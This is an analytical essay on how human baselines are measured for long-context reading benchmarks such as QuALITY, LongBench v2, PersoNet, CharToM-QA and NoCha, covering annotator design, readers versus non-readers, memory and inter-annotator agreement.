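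The timed group got 48.2% of the writers' questions right. They were evidently trying, because they got 83.8% on easier control questions whose answers they could find within the limit. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 40 seconds is enough to read 160 words, or roughly 4% of an average passage. Pang and colleagues had no human group that saw only the questions, so it is unclear how much even that reading contributed to the 48.2%. A 2021 language model trained on the task got 43.3% right from the questions and answer options alone.

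Pang and colleagues estimated human accuracy by recruiting three new annotators for each of 367 questions on 20 randomly chosen passages. These annotators had no influence on the gold labels, so their score, unlike LAMBADA's 100%, is a fair test. Their majority vote matched the gold label on 93.5% of the questions.

A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. Three people who are each right 85% of the time would reach about 94% together if their errors were independent. But people tend to get the same difficult questions wrong, so the benefit was probably smaller here. In the main data collection, individual annotators agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, although their own votes helped set that label. So the ceiling for a model that answers each question once should perhaps be around 90%.

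### When the gap decides which questions count as hard

Pang and colleagues also used the timed group to divide the benchmark into two subsets. Questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong form the HARD subset, and the rest form the EASY subset. HARD contains 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the total. Writers received a bonus for each sound question that most of the timed group got wrong.

| Questions | Timed group, majority of five | Untimed group, majority of three | Gap in points |
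|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | 0%, by definition | 89.1% | 89.1 |
| EASY | 100%, by definition | 97.0% | −3.0 |
| All | 50.1% | 93.5% | 43.4 |

The 43.4-point gap across all questions is informative, although the writers' bonuses contributed to it. The gaps for the HARD and EASY questions come largely from how the questions were sorted. A new timed group would get some of the HARD questions right and some of the EASY ones wrong, so its gaps would be less extreme. The same caution applies to any other question set that researchers select by who answered correctly and who didn't, such as GPQA Diamond.

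Even the size of the HARD subset proves little. If all the questions were equally difficult and each timed annotator had a 48.2% chance of answering any of them correctly, a majority of the five annotators would still miss about 53% of the questions by chance alone. The timed annotators' accuracy also rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search better. A question from the first round was therefore more likely to end up in HARD than an equally difficult one from the last.

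There is still good evidence that the two subsets differ. The new untimed annotators, who had no part in the sorting, scored eight points lower on HARD, and the models that Pang and colleagues tested also did worse on it. HARD contains 54.7% of the questions on fiction from Project Gutenberg and 40.0% of the questions on articles from the magazine *Slate*, as one might expect if stories are harder to search.

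The lower untimed score on HARD may partly reflect wrong gold labels rather than readers' errors. If a gold label is wrong, most timed annotators will fail the question whatever its difficulty, so selecting the questions they fail also selects bad labels. The untimed group's votes should have removed most of these, but annotators still disagreed with the gold label on 10.9% of the HARD questions and 3.0% of the EASY ones.

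People's failure to answer a question within 40 seconds also doesn't show that it requires long-range context. The answer may lie in one paragraph that shares no words with the question. Pang and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving models about 300 words from each passage, selected by searching for the correct answer. The best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people, so the researchers concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. But the models of 2021 were weak at reading comprehension, and might have missed those 15 points even if the excerpts had contained all the necessary information. Giving people the same excerpts would have been a much better test.

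### Whether LongBench v2's experts set a ceiling

QuALITY's untimed annotators could read a whole passage in one sitting. The documents in LongBench v2 have a median length of 54,000 words, which would take nearly four hours to read at 240 words a minute. The benchmark's human experts, chosen partly by their field of study, could search the documents and were allowed to answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. They scored 53.7% on the 503 questions. They answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions, and counting those as random guesses would raise the score to 55.7%.

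When OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% in 2024, the paper described this as surpassing human experts, who scored 53.7%. That is correct under the 15-minute limit, but it doesn't show that 53.7% is the most experts could score. In 15 minutes, an expert could read about 3,600 words, less than 7% of the median document. The experts knew the field, but were otherwise in much the same position as uninformed people given a searchable book and ten minutes. On questions that required comparing several academic documents, they spent a median of about six minutes per question and scored 22%, below the chance level of 25%. This suggests that they gave up, rather than that they reached the limit of what a researcher could do after reading the papers.

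The selection of questions lowered the human score as well. If an expert answered a question correctly within three minutes, its writer had to revise it. This accounted for 7% of the submissions that reached the experts, while another 8% failed for other reasons. If the easy 7% had stayed in the benchmark as correct answers, the human score would have been about 57%. So this filter explains only a few points of the low result. (Another filter had already removed questions that three language models all got right, and its effect on the human score is unknown.)

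*LongBench v2* also reports that the experts scored 100% on the 192 "easy" questions and 25.1% on the 311 "hard" ones. As with QuALITY, the people being scored had helped define the split. A question counted as hard if at least two of the three models failed it and the expert could not solve it within ten minutes. Under this definition, the 25.1% reflects correct answers that took longer than ten minutes, even though it is close to the score expected from random guessing. The rule as written would classify a question as easy if two models solved it and the expert didn't, so a perfect human score on the easy questions is surprising. Perhaps the expert's result counted for more in practice than the definition suggests.

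The paper's check of its own answers gives a better idea of the ceiling. The check covered 70 questions, together with the evidence that the writers had supplied, and 68 of the answers were judged completely correct. If the other questions are similar, a person who had read and understood everything could score around 97%. Nobody measured how close real readers would come to that. The 43-point gap between this figure and the experts' score may mostly reflect a lack of time, or questions that remain difficult even after careful reading.

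An experiment could settle this by giving experts as long as they needed, but the documents average 104,000 words, so reading the material for all 503 questions once would take about 3,600 hours. A random sample of 50 questions would still take about 360 hours. *NovelQA* and PersoNet avoided this by finding people who had already read the books, but gave up control over who those readers were and how much they remembered.

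## People who have read the book compared with people who have not

Two benchmarks about fictional characters, PersoNet and CharToM-QA, compare people who had read a novel with people who had not, and the readers did clearly better in both. PersoNet's readers and non-readers were different people, whereas in CharToM-QA each person answered questions about some novels they had read and some they hadn't, which makes its gap easier to interpret.

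### PersoNet's readers and non-readers

PersoNet's questions come from notes that people wrote about sentences they had underlined in e-book apps. Yu and colleagues collected public notes on Chinese translations of 33 classic novels and had annotators identify the notes that ascribe a personality trait to a character. The snippet is the text around the underlined sentence, up to 480 tokens, or about a page. The task is to choose the character's trait from five options, and two of the four wrong options come from the twenty most common traits.

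The annotation cost just $2,400 because the annotators read only the notes, not the novels. But the gold labels rest on casual remarks by app users, so Yu and colleagues had people who knew four of the novels check 431 notes. These readers judged 89.1% accurate and 1.2% wrong. The other 9.7% fitted the story at that point but might turn out false later, for instance because the novelist was misleading the reader.

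The human study used a sample of 160 questions from two novels, apparently *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Notre-Dame de Paris*, which supply all the paper's worked examples. Two people answered each question, one who had read the novel and one who had not. All the participants were co-authors of the paper, but none had seen the labelled data before.

| Questions | Readers | Non-readers | Gap in points |
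|---|---|---|---|
| Novel from the development set | 69.77% | 44.19% | 25.6 |
| Novel from the test set | 65.75% | 40.54% | 25.2 |
| Both novels | 67.92% | 42.50% | 25.4 |
| Both novels, unambiguous questions only | 73.50% | 50.42% | 23.1 |

The gap was almost the same for both novels, so the estimate that at least 32% of the questions need the book doesn't depend on one unusual novel.

The readers also marked 41 of the 160 questions, about a quarter, as having more than one right option. If exactly two options fit each time, even a perfect reader would pick the gold label only half the time on those questions and miss about 20 of them. Yu and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate an upper bound of 87.2%.

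The scores allow a rough check of that assumption. They imply that the readers got about 22 of the 41 ambiguous questions right, slightly more than half, as one would expect if they had narrowed each question to two options and guessed. The non-readers got only 8 right, which is about 20%, the chance level, so they probably couldn't tell which two options were plausible. The gap on the ambiguous questions was therefore about 33 points, and removing them makes the overall gap smaller. With so few questions this could be luck, but builders shouldn't assume that people can answer a question without the book just because its label is doubtful.

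Even on the unambiguous questions, the readers missed 31 of 117. Yu and colleagues estimate that 88–89% of the labels are correct, based on their checks of the notes and of the annotators' consistency. Wrong labels might account for around 14 of the 31 errors, and forgetting or differences of opinion about the characters might account for the rest. Translation also seems to have lowered scores slightly. Readers scored about 71% on the Chinese version of the task, where the traits keep the wording of the original notes, three points higher than on the English version.

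If the non-readers guessed at random on the roughly 56 questions they marked as unsolvable, they would have got about 11 right, which leaves 57 correct answers on the other 104. So even when they thought the page was enough, they would have been right only about 55% of the time. Some of these errors must come from bad labels, but others probably come from questions where non-readers can't tell that they need the book.

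In 17 of the 37 verified questions, readers needed the earlier story because several traits fitted the snippet. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the young prisoner Dantès listens with fascination to the Abbé Faria, and both "simple" and "impressionable" seem to describe him. The gold label is "simple" because Dantès has already shown that he is brave and determined, which is supposed to rule out "impressionable". Some readers of the novel would not find that convincing.

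In one of the 11 whose snippet made too little sense on its own, an old man called Noirtier asks why a glass and a decanter are empty, and the gold label is "intelligent". This makes sense only to someone who knows that he has been helping his granddaughter Valentine build up a resistance to poison. In one of the 9 that required reasoning from earlier events, a crowd waits for Esmeralda's public penance while Phoebus flirts with another woman, Fleur-de-Lys. Esmeralda is absent from most of the scene, but her gold label is "simple" because Phoebus had deceived her in much the same way.

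These examples make it plausible that having read the book accounts for much of the gap. But the co-authors knew what the study was meant to measure, and non-readers have little reason to struggle with a question they can mark as unsolvable. The paper also doesn't give the number of annotators. If there were only two or three on each side, the readers may have been better at judging characters, and the design would not reveal this.

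### CharToM-QA puts the same people on both sides

In *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by using every participant as both a reader and a non-reader. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and feel. Their benchmark, CharToM-QA, has 1,035 questions about what characters in 20 classic novels believe, intend, feel or want. These questions also come from readers' notes, but GPT-4o turned the notes into questions and wrote the incorrect answer options, and literature experts checked the questions.

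For the human study, Zhou and colleagues recruited eight people who had a doctorate or were working towards one, and sampled 150 multiple-choice questions about five of the novels. Each question went to one participant who had read the novel and one who hadn't. Each participant answered about 19 questions on novels they had read and the same number on novels they hadn't.

Statisticians call this a crossover design. An example with two invented participants shows its advantage. Anna gets 70% right on novels she has read and 50% on novels she hasn't, while Ben gets 50% and 30%, so reading the novel is worth 20 points to each of them. If Anna serves only as a reader and Ben only as a non-reader, the gap is 40 points. If they swap roles, it is zero. But if both answer equally many questions in each role, readers average 60% and non-readers 40%. The gap is then the correct 20 points, because Anna's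 greater ability raises both averages by the same amount.

The participants first answered using a short excerpt around the underlined sentence. They then saw an extended excerpt of about 2,000 tokens and could change their answers. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the questions by hand into direct ones, where the excerpt contains the answer or a paraphrase of it, and indirect ones, where it does not. The paper reports percentages for all 150 questions and for the 104 indirect ones, so readers can calculate the number of correct answers on the 46 direct questions by subtraction.

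| Questions | Excerpt | Readers correct | Non-readers correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | Short | 89 (59.3%) | 62 (41.3%) | 18.0 |
| All 150 | Extended | 93 (62.0%) | 73 (48.7%) | 13.3 |
| 104 indirect | Short | 57 (54.8%) | 35 (33.7%) | 21.2 |
| 104 indirect | Extended | 63 (60.6%) | 42 (40.4%) | 20.2 |
| 46 direct | Short | 32 (69.6%) | 27 (58.7%) | 10.9 |
| 46 direct | Extended | 30 (65.2%) | 31 (67.4%) | −2.2 |

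Zhou and colleagues describe their result as a gap of about 21 points between people who had read the novels and people who hadn't. That figure matches the gap on indirect questions with the short excerpt. For the whole sample, the gap was 18.0 points with the short excerpt and 13.3 with the extended one, so those are the appropriate figures to cite for the benchmark as a whole.

The direct questions are a useful control. Readers led on them by five answers with the short excerpt and trailed by one with the extended excerpt, roughly as expected if reading the novel helps only when the excerpt lacks the answer. On the indirect questions, the readers' lead hardly changed, from 22 answers to 21. If the participants had simply tried harder on novels they knew, they should have kept some of their advantage on the direct questions too. With only 46 questions, however, each answer is worth more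 than two percentage points, and a true advantage of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The extended excerpt closed about a quarter of the overall gap, mainly because non-readers got 11 more questions right. The information they had been missing for that part of the gap was apparently within a few pages of the snippet, so finding it didn't require long-range context. The share of the gap explained by nearby text could well be larger, because participants were revising earlier answers and may have stuck with some of them. A gap measured with a single short snippet therefore overstates how much a benchmark depends on distant parts of a book.

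The readers' scores are surprisingly low for a ceiling. Even with the extended excerpt, they got 57 of the 150 questions wrong. Forgetting can't fully explain this, since they missed 16 of the 46 questions whose answers were in the text they were given. Some of the options may have been misleading, or some gold labels doubtful. GPT-4o could use flaws in other models' answers to make the wrong options more tempting. Two people familiar with four of the novels checked 100 of the underlying notes and found 80 accurate, 13 open to interpretation and 7 inappropriate.

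With four answer options per question, the formula for the gap suggests that at least 24% of the questions need more than the short excerpt and at least 18% need more than the extended one. These minimums would be somewhat lower if the wrong options were tempting.

### What the crossover leaves open

The crossover removes differences in general ability, but people were not randomly assigned novels to read. People tend to finish novels that suit them. Someone who loved *Jane Eyre* and gave up on *War and Peace* after fifty pages may be better at understanding Jane than Pierre for reasons unrelated to remembering the plot. If so, they would do better on questions about *Jane Eyre* even if they had never read it, and this advantage would be included in the crossover's estimate of the effect of reading.

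The participants also knew which novels they had read, and may have given up sooner on questions about the others. The direct questions are only weak evidence against this. There were also only eight participants, so if one had guessed at random on every question about novels they had read, while the other readers answered competently, the readers' score would have fallen by several points.

Random assignment would solve most of this. An experimenter could take two little-known novels, have half of the participants read one and half the other, and then test everyone on both. At 240 words a minute, a novel of 100,000 words takes about seven hours, so eight participants would need 56 hours of reading. That is manageable for a benchmark that many laboratories will use, although the experiment would cover only two books.

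Another option is to test the same people before and after they get the information. *MMVU* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, did something similar with five participants and 120 questions. Participants averaged 49.7% without outside resources and 86.8% after using the internet and textbooks to review answers they were unsure about. They then received the relevant domain knowledge, revised the answers that were still wrong, and reached 95.3%. That final score is a generous upper bound, because learning that an answer is wrong already eliminates one option.

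Testing people before and after they read a novel would compare each person with themselves, but anyone who has seen the questions will read with them in mind. In the invented novel about the shop, a participant who had already been asked why Ines wouldn't count the money would notice immediately when chapter 3 mentioned that she never learned arithmetic. Asking different questions before and after would reduce this problem.

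### What it means to have read a book

Someone who has read *The Count of Monte Cristo* may have finished it last week or years ago, and the benchmarks differ in how well readers had to know a book. PersoNet's readers only had to have read it, while CharToM-QA's also had to be familiar with the characters. Yu and colleagues set a stricter standard for the annotators who labelled PRELUDE, the benchmark about invented back-stories. These annotators had to have read each book several times, be able to recall the plot in reasonable detail, and consult the book while labelling.

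The human accuracy of 82% comes from three other people with similar backgrounds, who judged 100 of the back-stories. Yu and colleagues also checked the reasons behind the answers and found that 79 answers were right for valid reasons. PRELUDE has only two options, so if the 18 wrong answers had all been random guesses, there should have been about 18 lucky guesses among the right answers. Only 3 right answers lacked a valid reason, so most of the errors probably came from definite but mistaken views rather than guesses.

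The calculations above treat a reader who lacks the relevant memory as guessing. A reader with a false memory does worse than guessing, so the readers' score, and hence the gap, can underestimate how many questions the book would help to answer.

Letting people reopen the book avoids much of this trouble. In *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding people through their life stories, three annotators with master's-level training in literature or linguistics could consult the original novel at any time. This human ceiling depends less on memory and more on whether people can find and interpret the evidence. It is also a fairer comparison for a model that has the whole text in its input, though readers answering from memory are arguably a better comparison for a model that relies on what it learned in training.

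### How much recent readers remember

A third approach is to test people who have just finished the book. In *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) invited members of Goodreads, an online community of readers, who had recently finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The 155 participants had finished it 7.5 days earlier on average. Each saw about ten pairs of passages and had to say which passage in each pair came first in the novel.

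Chance on this task is 50%. The participants scored 64% when the passages were 50 words long and 56% when they were 20 words long. Accuracy reached 76% for 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart, but people were reliably better than chance only when the passages were more than about 4,000 words apart. Correcting for guessing suggests that these readers knew the order of about 28% of the 50-word pairs overall, and about 52% of those more than 25,000 words apart.

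The experiment had no group of people who hadn't read the novel. Language models without access to the text scored 49–57% on pairs from nine books, including this one, so it is probably hard to infer the order of the passages from the passages alone.

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for 97 Goodreads members who had finished the novel within the previous 30 days. They were close to chance on passages near each other and clearly above chance on passages far apart. Both papers appear to draw on the same survey, so the later one is probably not an independent replication.

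A benchmark that asked which of two neighbouring scenes came first would therefore show almost no gap between readers and non-readers, even if the readers had finished the book last week. Nearly all the readers would have forgotten what they needed to know, so both groups would be guessing. The small gap wouldn't mean that people can answer the questions without the book.

The 28% does not carry over to PersoNet or CharToM-QA, however, because remembering where a passage came in a novel is much harder than remembering that Dantès is brave. Most people who finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* a month ago could probably still name the murderer, even if they couldn't put two of Poirot's conversations in order. Readers' scores on one kind of question are a poor guide to their scores on another, so builders need to test memory with the kind of question their benchmark contains.

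### False readers, film viewers and fans

The Goodreads survey is also a good model for deciding who counts as a reader. Participants gave the date they finished the novel and said whether they had read or listened to it and whether it was their first time. After the main task, they answered four simple questions about the plot. In their 2026 analysis, Pink and colleagues kept only participants who got at least three right.

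Someone guessing at random would pass such a check about 5% of the time if each question had four options, and 31% of the time if the questions were true-or-false. People who have watched an adaptation or read a summary could also pass easily, so the check is better at catching people who know nothing about the book than people who know it only from those sources.

If some people claim to have read the book but have not, the measured gap will be too small. For example, if one in five of PersoNet's readers had known no more than the non-readers, the gap between genuine readers and non-readers would have been about 32 points instead of 25. False claims seem unlikely from a handful of co-authors, who had little reason to pretend. They are more of a concern when researchers recruit strangers online and pay them only if they say they have read the book.

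Non-readers should also be checked, because they may know the plots from the many film versions of *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Notre-Dame de Paris*. Benchmark builders could give them the same plot questions and exclude those who pass, or at least report their results separately. The effect of a film may depend on the question. Someone who knows *Notre-Dame de Paris* only from Disney's 1996 version, in which Phoebus is a hero, would be unlikely to conclude that Esmeralda was "simple" for trusting him.

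Unlike forgetting, self-selection raises readers' scores. Goodreads members are probably keener readers than most, and people who found the novel tedious and stopped halfway don't appear in the sample. People who read a novel several times, as the PRELUDE annotators had, are probably also keener than most. They may also have discussed it with friends, read essays about it or studied it at university, and their scores would include what they learned from this.

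Recruiting fans as readers is mostly an advantage when measuring a ceiling, because the builder wants to know how well a person can do, but it is more of a problem when measuring the gap between readers and non-readers. If a fan answers a question about Esmeralda correctly because of a lecture on Victor Hugo, the answer adds to the gap without showing that the novel alone is enough. A study that recruits fans as readers and people who dislike novels as non-readers would probably find a large gap on almost any set of questions about fiction.

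### Films and short clips

Watching a film takes much less time than reading a novel, so researchers can have people watch one for the study. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) did this with 53 films and 24 participants. The benchmark has 868 pairs of claims about the films, one true and one false, worded as similarly as possible. The participants had also written claims for the benchmark, and they chose films they hadn't watched for that work. After watching a film once, they judged the claims about it one at a time, without notes or rewatching.

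They classified 90.5% of the claims correctly. They got both claims right in 84.1% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Unlike PersoNet and CharToM-QA, this study covered the full test set, although only one person judged the claims about each film. The films are mostly old and have few online reviews, so participants are less likely to have known the plots beforehand.

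The participants had just seen the film, while PersoNet's readers may have read the book years earlier, so the higher score doesn't show that people understand films better than novels. The claims were also about events that the writers considered central enough to remember, and Zaranis and colleagues removed 104 pairs after annotators complained about ambiguous, badly worded or overly detailed claims. Builders who want a high ceiling can learn from both choices, but a benchmark that keeps only memorable events is a poor test of whether people or models can keep track of minor details.

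No group judged the claims without watching the films, although this would have taken much less time than testing people who had watched them. The films average about 88 minutes, so watching all of them once takes 78 hours, while judging all 1,736 claims would take about seven hours at 15 seconds per claim. Random guessing gives 50%, but people who hadn't seen the films might do better if the true claims sound more natural than the altered ones. Without their score, readers can't tell how much of the participants' 90.5% score comes from having seen the films. Even a large gap between the two groups would not show that people had to connect distant parts of the story, because a single scene is enough to verify 49.4% of the true claims.

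Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare familiar and unfamiliar material at a much smaller scale in *AVMeme Exam*. Their benchmark has 1,032 well-known internet sounds and video clips, each at most 30 seconds long, with questions about what happens in them, what they mean and how people use them. Participants answered questions about clips they already knew and clips they had never come across, and the researchers report that participants still did well on the unfamiliar ones.

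A small drop is less surprising here than it would be for a novel. Everyone sees or hears the whole clip before answering, so familiarity adds only knowledge of the culture around it. That knowledge should help a great deal with a question about who first performed a song, but very little with one about whether the speaker sounds angry. Someone new to a clip may also already have the background a question requires. Jiang and colleagues note that whether a question needs outside knowledge depends partly on the person, since an experienced musician may recognise a composer's style on first hearing, while most listeners would need to look up the name.

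## Annotators' judgements of how much text a question needs

Benchmark builders can also ask annotators directly what an answer depends on. This requires only one group of annotators, and it can separate questions about a particular event from questions that need general familiarity with a character. PersoNet's non-readers made such judgements when they marked questions as unsolvable, and PRELUDE reports that 88% of its cases need evidence from several parts of the novel. The method's weakness is that annotators know what they used to reach an answer but may not notice that they could have reached it another way.

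### Guessing who is speaking in a television scene

Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) built the *TVSHOWGUESS* benchmark from the scripts of five American television series. They replaced the names of each scene's main characters with labels such as P0 and P1. The task is to match each label to a name on a list of the main characters present, with at most six per scene. The available context includes earlier scenes with the names left in.

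Two researchers coded 318 masked characters in 105 scenes from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. For each character, they recorded the evidence that identified the speaker, such as a personality trait, a memory of an earlier event or a name called out in the scene. They also recorded whether this evidence depended on earlier scenes. The dependence was direct if an earlier episode had shown the relevant event, and indirect if viewers had to infer something from earlier episodes, such as a character's personality.

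| Dependence on earlier scenes | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.64% | 32.45% |
| Direct | 26.49% | 36.42% |
| Indirect | 19.87% | 31.13% |
| Direct or indirect | 46.36% | 67.55% |

The coders agreed fairly well on these three categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Revising their rules after each of three practice rounds probably helped. Sang and colleagues still call the indirect category very subjective, because annotators remember different scenes and use different evidence.

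When the evidence was a character's memory of an event, the coders could find at least one relevant scene among the previous twenty. Twenty scenes of average length are about 17,000 tokens for *Friends* and 8,000 for *The Big Bang Theory*, much less than a novel.

### A near-perfect score without watching the seasons

An annotator who had not watched the seasons under evaluation also guessed the speakers, getting 98.68% right for *Friends* and 89.82% for *The Big Bang Theory*. These scores are hard to reconcile with the coders' judgements if the annotator knew nothing beyond the scene. In the simple model of the gap, such a person would solve the cases that don't need earlier scenes and guess at random on the rest. Random guessing gets about 35% right for *Friends* and 33% for *The Big Bang Theory*, so the expected scores are 70% and 55%. The annotator scored 29 and 35 points higher.

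The simplest explanation is that the annotator knew the characters from other seasons. Sang and colleagues say only that this person had not watched "the seasons under evaluation". The two scenes they print as examples of errors come from the eighth season of *The Big Bang Theory*, and someone who had watched the first seven would know the main characters very well. The annotator may also have read earlier scenes, which the task allows.

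Several details suggest that this person was well informed. The scores correspond to 149 of 151 characters and 150 of 167, and the two totals add up to the 318 characters that the researchers coded. In the study's interface, people guessed the speakers first and then identified the evidence they had used, so the annotator was probably one of the two coders. Someone who didn't know the earlier episodes could hardly have cited them as evidence or agreed with the other coder about when they mattered.

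The errors also suggest that the annotator rarely failed for lack of knowledge of the show. A second annotator, who had watched every episode, confirmed that most of them were on cases that nobody could solve from the script. In one, six friends discuss whether Stalin should have bred soldiers from gorillas, hippos or koalas, and several of them could have spoken almost any of the lines. An uninformed person would have failed mostly on cases that an expert could solve. One mistake looks like ignorance of the show, though it could also have been a slip. The annotator confused Penny with Raj in a scene where another character proposes dinner "with you and Leonard", although regular viewers know that Penny and Leonard are a couple.

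The coders identified 8.61% of the characters in *Friends* and 22.52% in *The Big Bang Theory* by ruling out the others on the list. Their rules counted such a character as needing earlier scenes only if identifying one of the others required them. If they applied this rule consistently, elimination within a scene can't account for high scores on the cases they marked as needing earlier scenes.

They seem to have broken the rule at least once, though, in the paper's example of indirect dependence. Joey, Rachel and Ross are in a café. P0 hands Rachel a cup of coffee, P1 replies "Thank you Joey", and P2 says he went through this with Ben and Carol. The coders identified P2 as Ross because Ben is his son and Carol his former wife. But the stage direction and the reply already identify Rachel and Joey, which leaves only Ross, so someone who has never seen *Friends* could solve it.

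The example of direct dependence also has an easier solution than the one the coders recorded. Leonard and Penny are on the stairs, and P0 says that "the guys and I" are thinking of investing in a comic book store. The coders identified Leonard because he had discussed the investment with his friends in an earlier scene. But many people who had missed that scene would still guess Leonard, either from the phrase "the guys and I" or from knowing roughly which of the two likes comics.

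The paper best supports the first explanation, that the annotator already knew the show. If that is right, 98.68% is a score with background knowledge, and the benchmark has no human baseline without it. The two examples show that there are also easier ways to identify a speaker, but not how common they are. A person who has never watched either show could settle this by guessing the speakers in the same 105 scenes. A score near 70% for *Friends* would support the coders' judgements, and a score near 90% would suggest that many of the cases they marked as dependent on earlier scenes can be solved without them.

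The share for *The Big Bang Theory* also needs caution, since the judgements of dependence seem to leave out 16 characters, perhaps because the coders considered them unsolvable. The percentages in its column match whole numbers of characters if the total is 151, but not if it is 167.

### Film raters who could read the earlier script

*Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same task with about 1,000 film scripts. In its benchmark, ToM-in-AMC, the candidates are up to five main characters of the film, whether or not they appear in the scene. The first three fifths of each script introduce the characters, and the test scenes come from the rest.

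Two raters guessed the speakers in 335 scenes from 11 films they had not seen. They identified 88.0% of the 569 masked characters correctly and reported needing earlier scenes for 311 of the 335 (92.8%). These two results would contradict each other if the raters had seen only the test scenes. Random guessing gets about 22% right, so guessing on those 311 scenes and answering the rest perfectly would give an expected score of roughly 28%.

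There is no contradiction, because the raters could read the script up to the scene in question. Although they had not seen the film, reading the script made them informed annotators, so 88.0% is a ceiling. It is in some ways a better ceiling than PersoNet's, because the raters had just read the text, so they had not had years to forget it and could not confuse it with the film. But Yu and colleagues did not measure a floor, so there is no gap to compare with the 92.8%.

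The 92.8% may also be too high because of how the study collected it. The interface told raters to read all of the script preceding the scene and, after they had named the speakers, asked whether they had read that script before answering. A rater who followed the instructions would say yes every time, even for scenes that anyone could solve without it, so the answers are a poor measure of whether a scene required the earlier script.

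Most of the main characters are men, and Yu and colleagues write that, because of this imbalance, female characters can always be identified without earlier scenes. Scenes contain 1.7 masked characters on average, so many have just one. If that character is the only woman among the candidates, a single "she" in the stage directions is enough to identify her.

Raters also used their knowledge of other films. For *Ghost Ship*, one rater had to decide who sees the ghost of a girl, and favoured Epps because the heroes of horror films often have such gifts. The rater still had to know that Epps was the hero, presumably from the script. The rater therefore used both the film's earlier scenes and knowledge of the genre, and a yes-or-no question about earlier scenes can't show how much each contributed.

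Some errors had nothing to do with missing context. In a scene from *South Park*, Stan and Kyle keep watch inside a prison camp, and their lines consist of remarks such as "Be careful, dude." A reader might well mark this scene as needing more context, even though reading the whole script doesn't help to tell the two speakers apart.

### Low agreement about the amount of text

After each question, Pang and colleagues asked QuALITY's untimed annotators how much of the passage someone needs to answer it correctly. The four options ranged from a sentence or two to most or all of the passage. The table combines the two highest options.

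| Amount judged necessary | HARD questions | EASY questions |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| At least a long paragraph or two, but less than a third | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| At least a third of the passage | 26.1% | 21.7% |

Annotators judged that HARD questions need more text than EASY ones, but the difference is much smaller than it should be if they meant their answers literally. A third of an average passage is about 1,300 words, which takes over five minutes to read, and the timed group had 40 seconds. If a question required that much text, the timed annotators would mostly have had to guess. When five people guess among four options, three or more are right only about 10% of the time, so about 90% of such questions should have ended up in HARD. HARD and EASY are almost equal in size, so ratings of "at least a third" should be almost nine times as common in HARD as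 in EASY, but they are only 1.2 times as common.

Part of the reason is that annotators hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median alpha was 0.12 for how much text a question needs, compared with 0.71 for the answers to the questions. This noise makes the ratings for HARD and EASY questions look more alike than they should.

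The annotators had little reason to think hard about their ratings of how much text a question needed. Pang and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers and for agreement about whether a question was answerable, but not for these ratings. Each passage also came with 80 items, made up of 20 questions and three follow-ups to each question.

The wording also allows annotators who agree completely about the evidence to give different ratings. In the invented novel about the shop, the passage explaining that Ines never learned arithmetic might be two sentences long. One annotator could reasonably say that the question about the cash box needs a sentence or two. Another might include the pages that introduce Ines and Mr Vasey, and a third might include everything that comes before that passage.

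With an alpha of 0.12, the ratings are nearly useless for picking out individual long-range questions. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.41 for the average of five raters. Reaching 0.7 would take about 17 raters per question. Averages over thousands of questions are more stable because random errors cancel out, but if most annotators overestimate the amount of text in the same way, adding questions will not correct the error.

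The higher agreement on TVShowGuess suggests that practice and written rules help, though there were only two coders, and they had worked out the rules together. Agreement doesn't prove a judgement is right, since both coders could overlook, for example, that Ross is the only name left on the list.

### How much of a novel NoCha's claims require

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked people to write claims about novels they had read, most of them published in 2023 or 2024. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs, each with a true claim and a very similar false one about the same event or character. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly.

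To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues hired other people who had read the same books, one for each of six books. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%. (An appendix gives 128 claims and 96.9%, but its count of 76 pairs implies 152 claims.) That score is for single claims, while the benchmark scores models on pairs. The readers got between 72 and 74 of the 76 pairs right (94.7% to 97.4%), depending on how many pairs the four disagreements fell in. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 76.7% of single claims right but only 55.8% of pairs, so comparing its pair score with the readers' claim score can slightly exaggerate the difference.

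For 121 pairs from eight books, annotators also judged how much of the book one needs to check the claims:

- **One or two sentences:** 12.4% (15 pairs)
- **A single longer passage:** 39.7% (48 pairs)
- **Reasoning over the whole book:** 47.9% (58 pairs)

More than half of the pairs need only one passage, though the benchmark gives the model a whole novel and that passage may still be hard to find. The paper doesn't report how well annotators agreed on these judgements. This matters given QuALITY's result, although three broad categories are probably easier to apply than QuALITY's four.

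An experiment with GPT-4o offers a partial check on the annotators' judgements. Karpinska and colleagues gave the model only excerpts of about 285 words each. A search method selected the excerpts based on the words they shared with the claim. Fifty excerpts made up 17% of a book on average. The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-4o judged correctly.

| Evidence judged necessary | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
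|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

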